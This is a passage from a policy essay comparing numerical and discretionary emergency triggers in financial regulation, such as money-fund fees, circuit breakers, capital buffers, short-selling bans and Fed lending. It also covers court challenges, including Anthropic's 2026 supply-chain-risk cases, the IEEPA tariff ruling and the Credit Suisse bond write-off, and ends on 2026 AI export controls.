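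On March 18 the Federal Reserve announced a program under Section 13(3) to lend to banks that bought assets from the funds, and withdrawals slowed sharply after the program opened on March 23. Officials used the "unusual and exigent circumstances" standard to stop a run that a numerical trigger had made worse.

The SEC's *Money Market Fund Reforms* (2023) abolished the gates and the link between liquid assets and fees, but it still uses a numerical trigger. Institutional prime and tax-exempt funds must now charge a fee when net withdrawals exceed 5 percent of assets in a day, unless the cost of meeting them is trivial, as K&L Gates' *Out With the Old in With the New* (2023) explains. Investors may still try to leave the day before a large outflow, but they now risk paying the cost of their own withdrawal. Under the old rule they risked losing access to their cash for two weeks, which many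 company treasurers would not accept on any terms.

### Trading halts

After the crash of October 1987, American stock exchanges adopted "circuit breakers", which stop all trading when a market index falls by a set amount. The first versions counted points on the Dow Jones index. A fixed number of points is a smaller percentage of a higher index, so these breakers became more sensitive as share prices rose. In October 1997 a fall of only 4.5 percent halted the market. After trading resumed, prices quickly fell to the next threshold and the exchanges closed early. Regulators then switched to percentages and raised the thresholds.

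The current American circuit breaker halts trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent. At 20 percent, the market closes for the day. China introduced a tighter version in January 2016, with a 15-minute halt at 5 percent and closure for the day at 7 percent.

| Date | First halt | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| January 4, 2016, China | 5% | The index reached 7% seven minutes after trading resumed |
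| January 7, 2016, China | 5% | The index reached 7% one minute after trading resumed |
| March 9, 2020, US | 7%, at 9:34 a.m. | The index closed 7.6% down |
| March 12, 2020, US | 7%, at 9:35 a.m. | The index closed 9.5% down |
| March 16, 2020, US | 7%, at 9:30 a.m. | The index closed 12% down |
| March 18, 2020, US | 7%, at 12:56 p.m. | The index closed 5.2% down |

The Chinese trading session of January 7 lasted about half an hour, and the regulator suspended the circuit breaker that night. Its spokesman denied that the breaker was the main reason for the slump but conceded that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect", according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). SHINE's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker* reports that the regulator also described a "magnet effect", in which the breaker prompted investors to sell as the index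 neared a threshold.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) models how this could happen without panic. In the model, two groups of investors disagree about how fast a company's dividend will grow, and the optimists borrow to buy more shares. Without a circuit breaker, the share price is the average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by each group's wealth. With one, the market closes for the rest of the day if the price falls to a set threshold.

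An optimist who still has debts when the market closes can't sell shares to repay them and could be ruined by bad news. So the optimists refuse to be in debt at that moment, and the price has to fall until the pessimists are willing to buy the shares the optimists no longer want. When the market closes, the price depends only on the pessimists, however little wealth they have.

Suppose, using invented figures, that optimists value a share at 100, pessimists value it at 90, and the optimists hold 80 percent of the wealth. The model's averaging formula gives a price of about 98 without a breaker, but the price is 90 at the moment of closure. Everyone can foresee this, so the optimists begin selling as the price nears the trigger, which makes the price lower and more volatile and the halt more likely. If the pessimists held 80 percent of the wealth, the price without a breaker would be about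 92, and the threat of closure would matter much less. The effect is therefore largest when optimists hold most of the wealth.

Investors in this first version of the model traded only for good reasons, so a halt could only do harm. The published paper, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), also allows for benefits. A circuit breaker can help investors overall if much of the trading it stops is irrational speculation, but hurt them if they trade mostly to share risk, according to an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Are "circuit breakers" overrated?* (2023).

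A magnet effect is hard to test for because a halt happens only when prices reach the line, so a study limited to days with a halt will always show prices heading towards it. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by studying trading in S&P 500 futures on all days from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that they found volatility rose as the market got closer to the breaker, and rose faster near it. That fits the model, although markets also tend to become more volatile after large falls for other reasons.

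Other studies reached different conclusions. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues) examined nine halts in six countries in March 2020 and found that price movements accelerated beforehand, although trading volume fell in most cases. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found that American traders held back from aggressive trading just before that month's halts, and that selling pressure eased afterwards. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that China's halts failed to calm the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news.

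The American halts went more smoothly. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) found that every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and that quoted prices soon became steadier. It concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Exchanges wrote the report with advice from large trading firms and an asset manager, so they were judging their own system. Their evidence is mostly before-and-after comparisons, which can't show how prices would have moved without a halt.

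The spacing of the thresholds is a plausible reason for the different results. After the first halt in China, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market, so investors had a strong reason to sell immediately. In the United States, the next threshold was six points away and would bring only another 15-minute pause, and none of the four falls reached it. But the Chinese market also had different investors and trading rules, and it had slumped sharply in 2015, so comparing two days in one country with four in another can't isolate the effect of spacing.

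Chen concludes that a threshold should be large compared with the market's normal movements, which are larger in China than in the United States. Chen also concludes that designers who rely on data from before a threshold existed will underestimate how often the market will reach it, because the threshold itself changes how people trade.

He also doubts that price is the right measure. A large fall may mean that the market is failing, or that it is working well and the news is terrible. He saw no obvious sign of malfunction in American trading as the index neared the threshold in March 2020. *Circuit breakers and market runs* models a related problem, in which some investors sell because they need cash today and others because they fear needing it tomorrow. Stopping the first group does harm and stopping the second can help, but the paper notes that a regulator may not be able to tell them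 apart.

### Lag, racing and the wrong measure

The capital ratios lagged behind the banks' real condition, investors rushed to withdraw before the money funds reached their threshold, and both the capital ratios at Silicon Valley Bank and the price falls of March 2020 measured something other than the danger that mattered. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Capital ratios lag partly because banks report them only once a quarter, which also makes it harder for depositors to withdraw ahead of a trigger. Regulators could reduce the lag by collecting the ratios daily at market prices. But if they also published them, depositors could rush to withdraw as a bank neared its threshold, as fund investors did.

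Keeping the number secret would prevent a race, but nobody could plan around it, and outsiders could not check whether officials had followed it. Adding more measures reduces the risk of watching the wrong one, but causes more false alarms if any single measure can trigger action. Drafters who set thresholds for computing power or damage in AI laws face the same choices.

Whether people race to act before a threshold is reached also depends on what they could lose by waiting. A fund investor could lose access to cash for two weeks, while a trader in New York faced a delay of 15 minutes. Numerical triggers are therefore safest for measures that are short, mild or easy to reverse.

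### What numbers do well

On each of the four days in March 2020, trading stopped in more than 9,000 securities without any official having to decide whether there was an emergency. At the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where futures on the same index trade, staff halted trading by hand after hearing of each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute, and some 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. That is quick for people, and they had the advantage of a numerical trigger that determined when to act. By comparison, the authorities took a weekend to make their findings in March 2023.

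People can also prepare for a trigger set by a number. FDIC officials told GAO that the 90-day deadline for closing a critically undercapitalized bank gives possible buyers time to examine its assets, which leads them to bid more. After the first American trading halt in 2020, traders learned how each exchange handled orders during a pause, and by the fourth halt shares were reopening faster.

Numbers also help officials resist pressure. A state regulator who wants to close a local bank may face lobbying from its owners, its borrowers and the politicians who know them. Regulators told GAO that the capital lines empower state officials to close failing banks despite "significant pressure to forbear", meaning to give the bank more time. An official can answer that the law leaves no choice, whereas under a general standard the official has to defend a personal judgment that the bank is beyond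 saving.

The best argument for numbers, though, is that officials with discretion often waited even when they knew a bank was in trouble and had the power to act. GAO studied 252 banks that failed between 2008 and September 2010 and found that regulators had put 82.5 percent of them on a watch list within the two years before failure. The median time between listing and failure was 631 days. Yet in many cases regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or crossed a capital threshold. In 2023, FDIC supervisors did not substantially downgrade Signature Bank until the day before it failed.

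Supervisors have understandable reasons for waiting, since early action can damage a bank that might have recovered, and they will get the blame. A numerical trigger based on bad loans or rapid growth would have forced them to act in many of these cases. It would also have caught some healthy banks, which may be why regulators declined to add such triggers after 2011.

A numerical trigger still leaves some discretion, because someone can usually change or relax the rule. The Chinese regulator dropped its circuit breaker after four trading days. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks short of capital were more likely than small ones to receive aid or extra time. A numerical trigger protects an official from pressure only if the people applying the pressure can't get the number changed.

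### The buffer guide: a number that officials may overrule

A mixed trigger can keep some of these advantages and leave room for judgment. For example, under the old rule on money market funds, a fund whose weekly liquid assets fell below 10 percent had to charge a 1 percent fee on withdrawals unless its board decided that the fee was not in the fund's best interests, as Mondaq describes. The number set the default, and the board had to decide to depart from it. This arrangement went untested in March 2020 because funds stayed well above 10 percent.

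International rules on bank capital use a number more loosely still. Since 2010 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of regulators from the main financial centres, has recommended that banks build up an extra buffer of capital when lending booms and draw on it when the boom ends. To help national authorities decide when to raise the buffer, the committee proposed a guide based on the credit-to-GDP gap. An authority divides total lending to households and businesses by the country's annual output, and then subtracts the ratio's long-run trend. If the gap is g percentage points, the guide for the buffer, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, is:

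- zero if g is 2 or less
- 2.5 × (g − 2)/8 if g is between 2 and 10
- 2.5 if g is 10 or more

A gap of 6 points therefore implies a buffer of 1.25 percent. The committee told authorities not to follow the formula mechanically. They should use their judgment to set the buffer, consider other evidence such as property prices, and explain their decisions. The formula gives everyone a common starting point and makes inaction visible, since an authority that leaves its buffer at zero while the gap is 8 points should explain why.

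This freedom matters most when the boom ends. In a recession, output falls faster than outstanding debt, so the ratio can rise when banks need relief. If lending is 150 percent of output and output then drops by a tenth, the ratio rises to 167 percent with no new lending. An authority that followed the formula might then tighten during the recession. The Bank of England used its own judgment both to raise its buffer and to cut it. It had set the buffer at 1 percent by late 2018, although the formula gave zero because British lending was far below its trend. On March 11, 2020, it responded to the pandemic by cutting the buffer to zero with immediate effect, without waiting for new lending figures.

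An authority reluctant to act can overrule a guide for years. A guide also offers little protection against political pressure, since bankers and politicians know that the authority could always decide otherwise. A drafter could strengthen the guide by requiring officials to publish an explanation within a fixed time whenever they depart from the number.

### Short selling: a number for the first day, a finding for longer

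A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Regulators sometimes ban the practice in a crisis because they fear it drives prices down further. The European Union's Short Selling Regulation of 2012 gives national regulators two routes to a ban.

The quick route, in Article 23, opens when the price of a liquid share falls by 10 percent or more in a day from the previous close. Other instruments have their own thresholds. The regulator must then consider whether a restriction would be appropriate to prevent a disorderly decline. If a company admits to fraud and its shares drop by 30 percent, the regulator may decide that the fall is a sensible response to the news and impose no restriction. A restriction lasts until the end of the next trading day at most, but the regulator can extend it by up to two trading days if the price falls substantially again.

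For anything longer, Article 20 requires a finding in general terms. Adverse events or developments must constitute a serious threat to financial stability or market confidence. The measure must also be necessary, and its harm to market efficiency must not be out of proportion to its benefits. A ban on this basis can last three months, and the regulator can renew it.

European regulators used both routes in March 2020, when several of them restricted short selling (Sidley, *2020 Hindsight*, 2020). After share prices collapsed on Thursday, March 12, the Spanish regulator banned short sales of 69 stocks for the Friday, and the Italian regulator banned short sales of 85. The numerical trigger let them act overnight on figures that anyone could check. They then had a weekend to consider the broader question, and the following week Spain, Italy and France imposed bans lasting a month or more.

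This arrangement resembles Ackerman's proposal to let the executive act alone for a short time and then require a vote, except that a longer ban requires a better reason instead. A 10 percent fall lets the regulator act quickly, but the regulator must still judge whether the fall is disorderly. A longer ban does not require a 10 percent fall, so a crisis that begins differently can still qualify. Because the first ban is short, a false alarm does less harm, and traders have little reason to rush to sell before the fall reaches 10 percent.

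A drawback of this design is that officials may find the longer ban easier to adopt once a temporary ban is in place, because letting the temporary ban lapse may look like a decision to expose the market to attack. Requiring fresh reasons for the longer ban does not remove that temptation, but it does leave a record of how officials dealt with it.

### Five eligible participants: a number as a floor

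In 2010, Congress limited Section 13(3) to programs with "broad-based eligibility" and left the Federal Reserve to define the term. Under the Federal Reserve Board's 2015 regulation, a program is not broad-based if fewer than five persons or entities are eligible to participate. A program open to five or more must also serve an identifiable market or sector and must not be meant to rescue particular companies.

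The number sets a minimum that rules out the clearest rescues of a firm, such as the loans to Bear Stearns and AIG, without any argument about what the Board intended. If a program meets the minimum, the Board still has to judge whether it serves a market or rescues a firm.

Whether the other authorisations of 2008 would satisfy the rule can depend on what is counted. On September 21, the Board approved loans to the securities subsidiaries of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch. If each firm counts once, there are only three and the program fails. But each firm had more than one subsidiary, so a lawyer who counted legal entities separately might reach five. A drafter who sets a minimum of this kind should say whether affiliated companies count as one.

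The rule's minimum also applies to the number of firms that may borrow, not the number likely to. Suppose one large securities dealer is about to fail and four healthy competitors don't need money. A program open to all five would meet the minimum, even though only the failing dealer would use it. Because the Board decides who is eligible, nobody outside the Federal Reserve can rush to act before the number is reached, as fund investors did. For the same reason, the number does little to restrain a Board that has already decided to lend. In a case like this, the restraint has to come from the ban on rescuing particular companies, which depends on the Board's account of its own purpose.

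## How the wording decides what can be contested

The rule that at least five firms must be eligible for a Section 13(3) program restrains the Federal Reserve only if somebody can object when the Board breaks it. In an American court, that person must first show "standing", meaning a concrete injury that a ruling could remedy. Emergency lending rarely causes such an injury. The borrower gets money, its creditors get paid, and taxpayers who dislike the loan generally can't sue. A bank that had to help pay for the 2023 deposit guarantees would have a better claim to standing. A company that the government taxes, seizes or excludes from contracts can easily show injury, so most rulings on findings of this kind concern burdens the government imposed rather than rescues.

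If a challenger has standing, the standard of review then determines how much the judge defers to the agency. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The judge asks whether officials considered what the law told them to consider and explained how the evidence led to their decision, not whether the judge would have decided the same way. Neither Section 13(3) nor the systemic risk exception has its own review clause, so this general test would presumably apply to both.

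Assigning the decision to the President can remove even that test. In *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the President is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act. Two years later, in *Dalton v. Specter*, it held that courts cannot review how a President uses discretion granted by statute. A drafter who moves a finding from the Treasury Secretary to the President therefore removes most ordinary review without changing the description of the emergency.

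### Which findings a court may see

Under the orderly liquidation authority, the Treasury Secretary must petition a federal court in Washington if the firm's board does not consent to receivership. The judge may review only whether two findings are arbitrary and capricious: that the firm is a financial company, and that it is in default or in danger of default. The Secretary must also submit the finding that the firm's failure would have "serious adverse effects", but the judge cannot refuse the petition on the ground that this finding is weak.

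Under the U.S. Code, the judge has 24 hours to rule on the petition. If the judge doesn't rule in that time, the petition succeeds automatically. A judge who rules against the Secretary must give reasons, and the Secretary can immediately correct the petition and refile it.

The definition of a financial company includes a numerical threshold that a company could use in a challenge. Apart from bank holding companies and firms already under Federal Reserve supervision, a company must in general earn at least 85 percent of its revenue from financial activities to qualify. A firm that earned 80 percent could use its accounts to argue that it falls outside the definition, and a judge could check them in an afternoon. "In danger of default" is much harder to dispute in a day, because the company would have to contest a forecast by officials who have seen its rivals' accounts as well as its own.

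Creditors and shareholders have no part in the hearing. The Secretary files under seal, and anyone who recklessly reveals the case risks a fine of up to $250,000 and five years in prison. Only the company, acting through its board, can appeal an approval. It has 30 days to do so and can contest only the same two findings, and no court may pause the liquidation in the meantime. If the company won its appeal months later, the FDIC might already have sold much of its business.

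No one could challenge the arrangement in advance, either. A group of states contested its constitutionality soon after Congress passed it, but the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2015 that they could not sue because any harm to them was still speculative.

Congress had used a different method in the rescue law of October 2008. The U.S. Code's *Judicial review and related matters* lets courts review everything the Treasury Secretary did under that law for arbitrariness, but it bars them from issuing injunctions to stop the main rescue actions unless the Secretary violated the Constitution. A challenger could attack any of the Secretary's reasons but usually could not halt a purchase. This protects an emergency measure as well as the liquidation law does, while still letting a court rule afterwards that the finding was arbitrary. Under the liquidation law, no court will ever rule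 on "serious adverse effects" in this kind of proceeding, so officials will have no precedent to guide the next finding.

Other banking laws allow a challenge only once officials have acted. *United Western Bank v. Office of Thrift Supervision* concerned a law that let a regulator put a savings association into receivership if certain grounds existed "in the Director's discretion". The court called the decision "highly discretionary" but still reviewable, provided the association sued within 30 days of losing control.

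### Whose reading of a vague word counts

For forty years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute that it administered. The FDIC and the Treasury relied on this practice, called *Chevron* deference after a 1984 case, when they defended the 2008 guarantee of all banks. The Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may give weight to a reading that an agency has held consistently and explained well.

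The change affects only part of an emergency finding. Poole says circumstances cannot be "exigent" when there is time to ask Congress. That is a claim about what the word means, and a court would now settle it without deferring to the Federal Reserve. Whether the commercial paper market was in bad enough shape on October 7, 2008 is a judgment about facts, and *Loper Bright* left deferential review of such judgments in place.

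The Court also accepted that Congress sometimes deliberately leaves a judgment to an agency. A statute may tell the agency to define a term, or give it discretion through a word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge then determines the limits of that delegation and checks that the agency reasoned sensibly within them. "Secured to the satisfaction of the Federal Reserve Bank" is a clear delegation because it names who must be satisfied. "Unusual and exigent circumstances" does not refer to anyone's opinion, so a court has more reason to ask what the words require.

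A single verb can affect whether a finding can be challenged in court. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the director of the CIA dismiss an employee whenever he "shall deem" it necessary or advisable in the country's interests. The Court pointed out that Congress had not written "when it is necessary". It held that employees could not challenge such dismissals under the statute but could still bring constitutional claims. The systemic risk exception also depends on what the Secretary "determines", but it describes the harm in more detail than the CIA law did and requires a written basis, so a court would probably be more willing to review the Secretary's finding.

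*Loper Bright* matters most for vague words about what officials may do. If the FDIC again argued that "other action" allowed it to help healthy banks, a judge would choose between that reading and GAO's objections, and would no longer ask only whether the FDIC's reading was reasonable.

### Criteria that an agency publishes for itself

An agency can also make a vague standard easier to challenge by explaining how it will apply the standard. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators led by the Treasury Secretary, can place a nonbank company under Federal Reserve supervision if distress at the company "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". In 2012 the council published guidance that listed six categories of evidence. Three of them, including the company's debt and its access to cash, were meant to show how vulnerable the company was to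 distress.

The council designated the insurer MetLife in December 2014, and MetLife sued. In March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer cancelled the designation. She found that the council had departed from its guidance without admitting it, by assuming MetLife was in distress and asking only what would follow. The guidance also defined a threat to stability as one severe enough to damage the wider economy. The council had described how losses might spread from MetLife to other firms but had not estimated their size. The Federal Reserve had made such an estimate for Citigroup in 2008.

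MetLife only had to show that the council had not considered a question it had promised to consider. It did not have to prove that its failure would pose no threat to financial stability, which would have been hard.

Collyer also held that the council should have considered what supervision would cost MetLife, although the guidance had not promised this. She relied on the word "appropriate" in the statute, because the Supreme Court had ruled in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) that a similar use of the word required the agency to consider cost. So a vague word can help a challenger once a court has interpreted it as imposing a duty.

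The government dropped its appeal in 2018, and no higher court reviewed her reasoning. The council can also change its guidance. In 2023 it removed the commitment to assess how likely a company was to get into distress. An agency bound by its own criteria has to follow them or say openly that it is changing them. A judge might be more forgiving of officials who departed from guidance over a weekend than of a council that had studied MetLife for more than a year.

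### Definitions and required steps

In a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, judges in two courts applied different laws to almost the same facts, which made the dispute close to an experiment on wording. Early in 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

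| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713, from a 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| The broadest verb in the definition | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Interim ruling | Injunction against the government, March 26 | Request to suspend the designation refused, April 8 |
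| Main ruling | Designation set aside, August 27 | Designation upheld by two votes to one, September 25 |

In California, Congress's procedural conditions helped Anthropic win quickly. The statute required the Department to consider less intrusive measures before excluding a supplier, and the judge found that it had probably failed to do so. She could decide this without knowing anything about military software, by checking whether the written finding dealt with the alternatives. The court's *Preliminary Injunction Order* then barred the agencies from enforcing the measures while the case continued. In August the judge also ruled that the Department had retaliated against Anthropic's speech and denied it a fair process. She thought the Department had not behaved as if it really feared sabotage.

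The same kind of objection failed in the D.C. Circuit. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that the Secretary could prefer "a clean break" to a slow study of every use of Claude. Anthropic also objected that it had received no advance notice, but the court called any error harmless because the Department later sent its evidence, considered Anthropic's reply and kept its decision. Officials can therefore repair a missing step while a case is under way, so a challenger who relies on that step has to win before they repair it.

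The definition mattered more in the end. The majority read "manipulate" to cover any change to Claude that could stop it from working as the Department wanted. The test, it wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the Department "reasonably feared" such a change. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that neighbouring words in the definition, such as "sabotage", limited "manipulate" to deceptive and subversive acts, which did not include openly enforcing a contract.

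The D.C. Circuit majority ruled differently from the California court in September, but said it had "no quarrel" with that court's conclusions under the narrower definition. Coming from judges who reached the opposite result, that remark is good evidence that the wording made a difference. The two results do not prove that the wording decided the cases, because the judges and some of the claims were also different. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it also weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference in an active military conflict.

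On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The California ruling could also be appealed further.

### The power that a finding releases

A challenger who cannot disprove an emergency can still argue that the law does not allow the government's response to it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President act against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad after declaring a national emergency. In 2025 President Trump declared one emergency over drug trafficking and another over "large and persistent" trade deficits, and imposed tariffs under both. A persistent deficit does not seem unusual, but the U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether either emergency was real. In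 *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), it held by six votes to three that the Act does not authorize tariffs.

The case depended on whether the power to "regulate" importation included the power to impose tariffs. The majority found no other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The act lists nine verbs, among them "block" and "prohibit", and none refers to raising revenue. The act also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of it unconstitutional. In nearly fifty years, no President had used the act to impose a tariff.

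Three of the six justices in the majority added that a President needs clear authorisation for a power of such economic importance. They refused to make an exception for emergency laws, and repeated a warning from a 1952 case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The requirement of clear authorisation therefore had no majority, though the Court had rejected a similar request to exempt emergency laws when it struck down student loan cancellation in 2023.

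The act allows measures only "to deal with" the declared threat. Earlier in the same litigation, in May 2025, a trade court ruled that tariffs on lawful goods did not deal with drug smuggling but only put pressure on foreign governments. The higher courts decided the case on other grounds. Even so, the phrase allowed the trade court to rule on the connection between the measure and the threat, when judges would have hesitated to say whether the threat was extraordinary.

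The litigation over AIG was similar. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder, sued over the shares the government took in return for the 2008 rescue. Starr argued that Section 13(3) let the Federal Reserve charge interest on a loan but not take the borrower's shares, and the case depended on that question rather than on whether circumstances in September 2008 were unusual and exigent. In June 2015 a trial judge agreed with Starr but awarded no money, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and left its shareholders with nothing.

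An appeals court threw out that ruling in 2017. It held that a shareholder could not sue over the new shares because any claim belonged to AIG. The court did not decide whether Section 13(3) allows the Federal Reserve to take shares, so a future borrower could raise the question again. A company that badly needs the loan is unlikely to raise it when borrowing.

### A defined event in a contract

Banks issue Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which regulators count as part of the bank's capital and whose terms allow the bank to cancel the debt in a crisis. On March 19, 2023, during the weekend when UBS agreed to take over Credit Suisse, the Swiss regulator FINMA ordered the failing bank to cancel all of its AT1 bonds, which had a face value of about 16.5 billion Swiss francs. Around 3,000 investors appealed.

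The terms allowed cancellation after a "viability event". In October 2025, in the first case to be decided, the Federal Administrative Court held that no such event had occurred (*Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023*, 2025). Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements, and the state had helped it get cash, whereas the contract referred to help that improved its capital. CDBF's *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law*, a commentary from a Swiss centre for banking law, adds that Credit Suisse itself had written in an email that Sunday afternoon that the terms did not permit cancellation. The court also interpreted unclear wording against Credit Suisse because it had issued the bonds.

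The defined event had the same defect as the capital ratios at Silicon Valley Bank, in that it measured capital when the bank was facing a run. CDBF criticises the court for separating capital from the run. Depositors were leaving because they feared more losses, and the authorities believed the bank could not survive the weekend without a large injection of capital. CDBF also points out that the bonds were trading at about 30 percent of face value, so investors plainly expected they might lose everything. This is a fair account of the crisis, but the bonds contained a particular condition, and a low market price does not show that it was met.

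FINMA had also relied on general wording in Swiss statutes and in an emergency ordinance, and the court treated the vagueness of that wording as a reason to annul the decision. It held that such a serious interference with property needed a clear legal basis, and it found the banking law's provision on protective measures too vague. It also found that the ordinance did not define precisely enough when FINMA could order a cancellation, and that the government could not delegate to FINMA its own constitutional responsibility for judging what the emergency required.

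FINMA (2025) announced that it would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court, and the Federal Administrative Court suspended the other cases (*Suspension of AT1 cases*, 2025). The appeal was still pending on October 22, 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026).

Two related rulings have favoured the government. In October 2025 the Federal Supreme Court rejected a shareholder's claim for damages. In its written reasons, the court accepted that the conditions for emergency law existed in March 2023. Handelszeitung's *Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht* (2026) discusses these reasons and suggests they leave some possibilities open. In October 2026 the court also upheld an order cutting the bonuses of Credit Suisse's top three levels of management (*Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut*, 2026). According to Bilanz, the judges faulted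 the lower court for reading the law too narrowly and ignoring what the legislature intended.

These rulings make FINMA more likely to win on whether there was an emergency and on how generously to read the law, but they do not settle whether a viability event occurred. FINMA could lose on the contract and still win the appeal if the judges accept the ordinance as a separate basis for its order.

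### How long a challenge takes

Most of these rulings came too late to affect the emergency, whichever side won.

| Action in dispute | Time until a court ruled | Position in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's designation under the narrower law | About three weeks, to the injunction | In force until the injunction |
| Anthropic's designation under the broader law | Almost seven months | In force; the 180-day limit for removing Claude expired three weeks before the ruling |
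| Tariffs on imports from nearly all countries | Almost eleven months, to the Supreme Court's ruling | In force |
| MetLife's designation | Fifteen months | MetLife remained under Federal Reserve supervision |
| Cancellation of Credit Suisse's bonds | Two and a half years, to the first ruling | The bonds remained cancelled |
| The government's stake in AIG | Nearly seven years, to the trial ruling | The government sold all its shares |

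Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their own orders, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court decided, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains. How quickly a challenge can stop an emergency action depends less on how precise the trigger is than on whether a court can, and will, suspend the action while it considers the case. Judges weigh the harm of leaving the action in place against the harm of suspending it, and during an emergency officials can usually describe the harm of suspension in alarming terms.

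A late ruling still matters if a court can undo the measure. The government can release MetLife from supervision or repay a tariff. It is much harder to restore a cancelled bond after the bank that issued it has merged into another. The Swiss court has not yet decided what the bondholders should get, and CDBF doubts that anyone can restore the bonds. It suggests that any damages might be well below face value, given the bonds' price before that weekend.

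### Are vague triggers easier to challenge?

The American cases suggest that a precise description of the emergency is easier to challenge in court than a vague one, nearly the reverse of what drafters often hear. Challengers did best when they could point to a definition, a published criterion, a required step or a limit on the power. Starr did not win by showing that 2008 was ordinary, nor the importers by showing that trade deficits were no threat. The 85 percent revenue test would likewise give a company under threat of liquidation something specific to contest.

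These cases are a biased sample, because lawyers choose the arguments they expect to win. If few lawyers attack a general finding of emergency, the reason may be that courts would defer to it or that most of the emergencies were real. The conclusion would be safer if several challengers had tried to disprove a finding and lost. The California ruling also shows that general wording may not protect officials, since a judge may refuse to believe a finding that their own conduct contradicts.

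The common claim is more accurate for vague words that describe the power. The word "regulate" was not enough to authorize tariffs, and *Loper Bright* makes such outcomes more likely because officials can no longer win just by showing that their reading is reasonable. The Swiss court went further and required precision about both when FINMA could act and what it could do, though its judgment is under appeal. In the United States, a drafter who wants a flexible trigger to survive in court should describe the emergency broadly and the permitted measures exactly.

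Vague triggers attract political disputes, such as Poole's complaint about the commercial paper program, which can last for decades because no one has the authority to end them. A dispute over whether a company earns 85 percent of its revenue from finance ends when someone adds up the accounts, though lawyers may first argue over which revenue counts.

The wording also determines whether anyone can contest a refusal to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should normally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), it held that courts can compel only a specific action that the law requires. Under section 13(3), the Board "may" authorise lending, so Lehman could not have forced it to lend, however unusual and exigent the circumstances were. To let a court correct a missed emergency,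 a legislature would have to write that officials "must" take a stated action once a stated fact exists. A numerical threshold suits such a duty far better than a general standard, but it would also compel officials to act on a false alarm.

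## The emergency triggers in the American AI bills of 2026

In June 2026 the American government decided that foreigners should not have access to a new AI model. It had no emergency law written for AI models, so officials used export controls. Three proposals from the same year contain triggers meant for such situations, and the June order is a good test of them.

### Export controls as a stopgap

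Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in the second week of June. It was the first public model in the company's Mythos class, whose models are very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic employees, could use Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

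Lutnick's letter said that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter's two legal grounds. A 2018 act allows interim controls on emerging technologies "essential to national security", and the Commerce Department's regulations let it demand a licence when there is "an unacceptable risk of diversion" to foreign military intelligence. Both standards are open-textured, with no numerical threshold.

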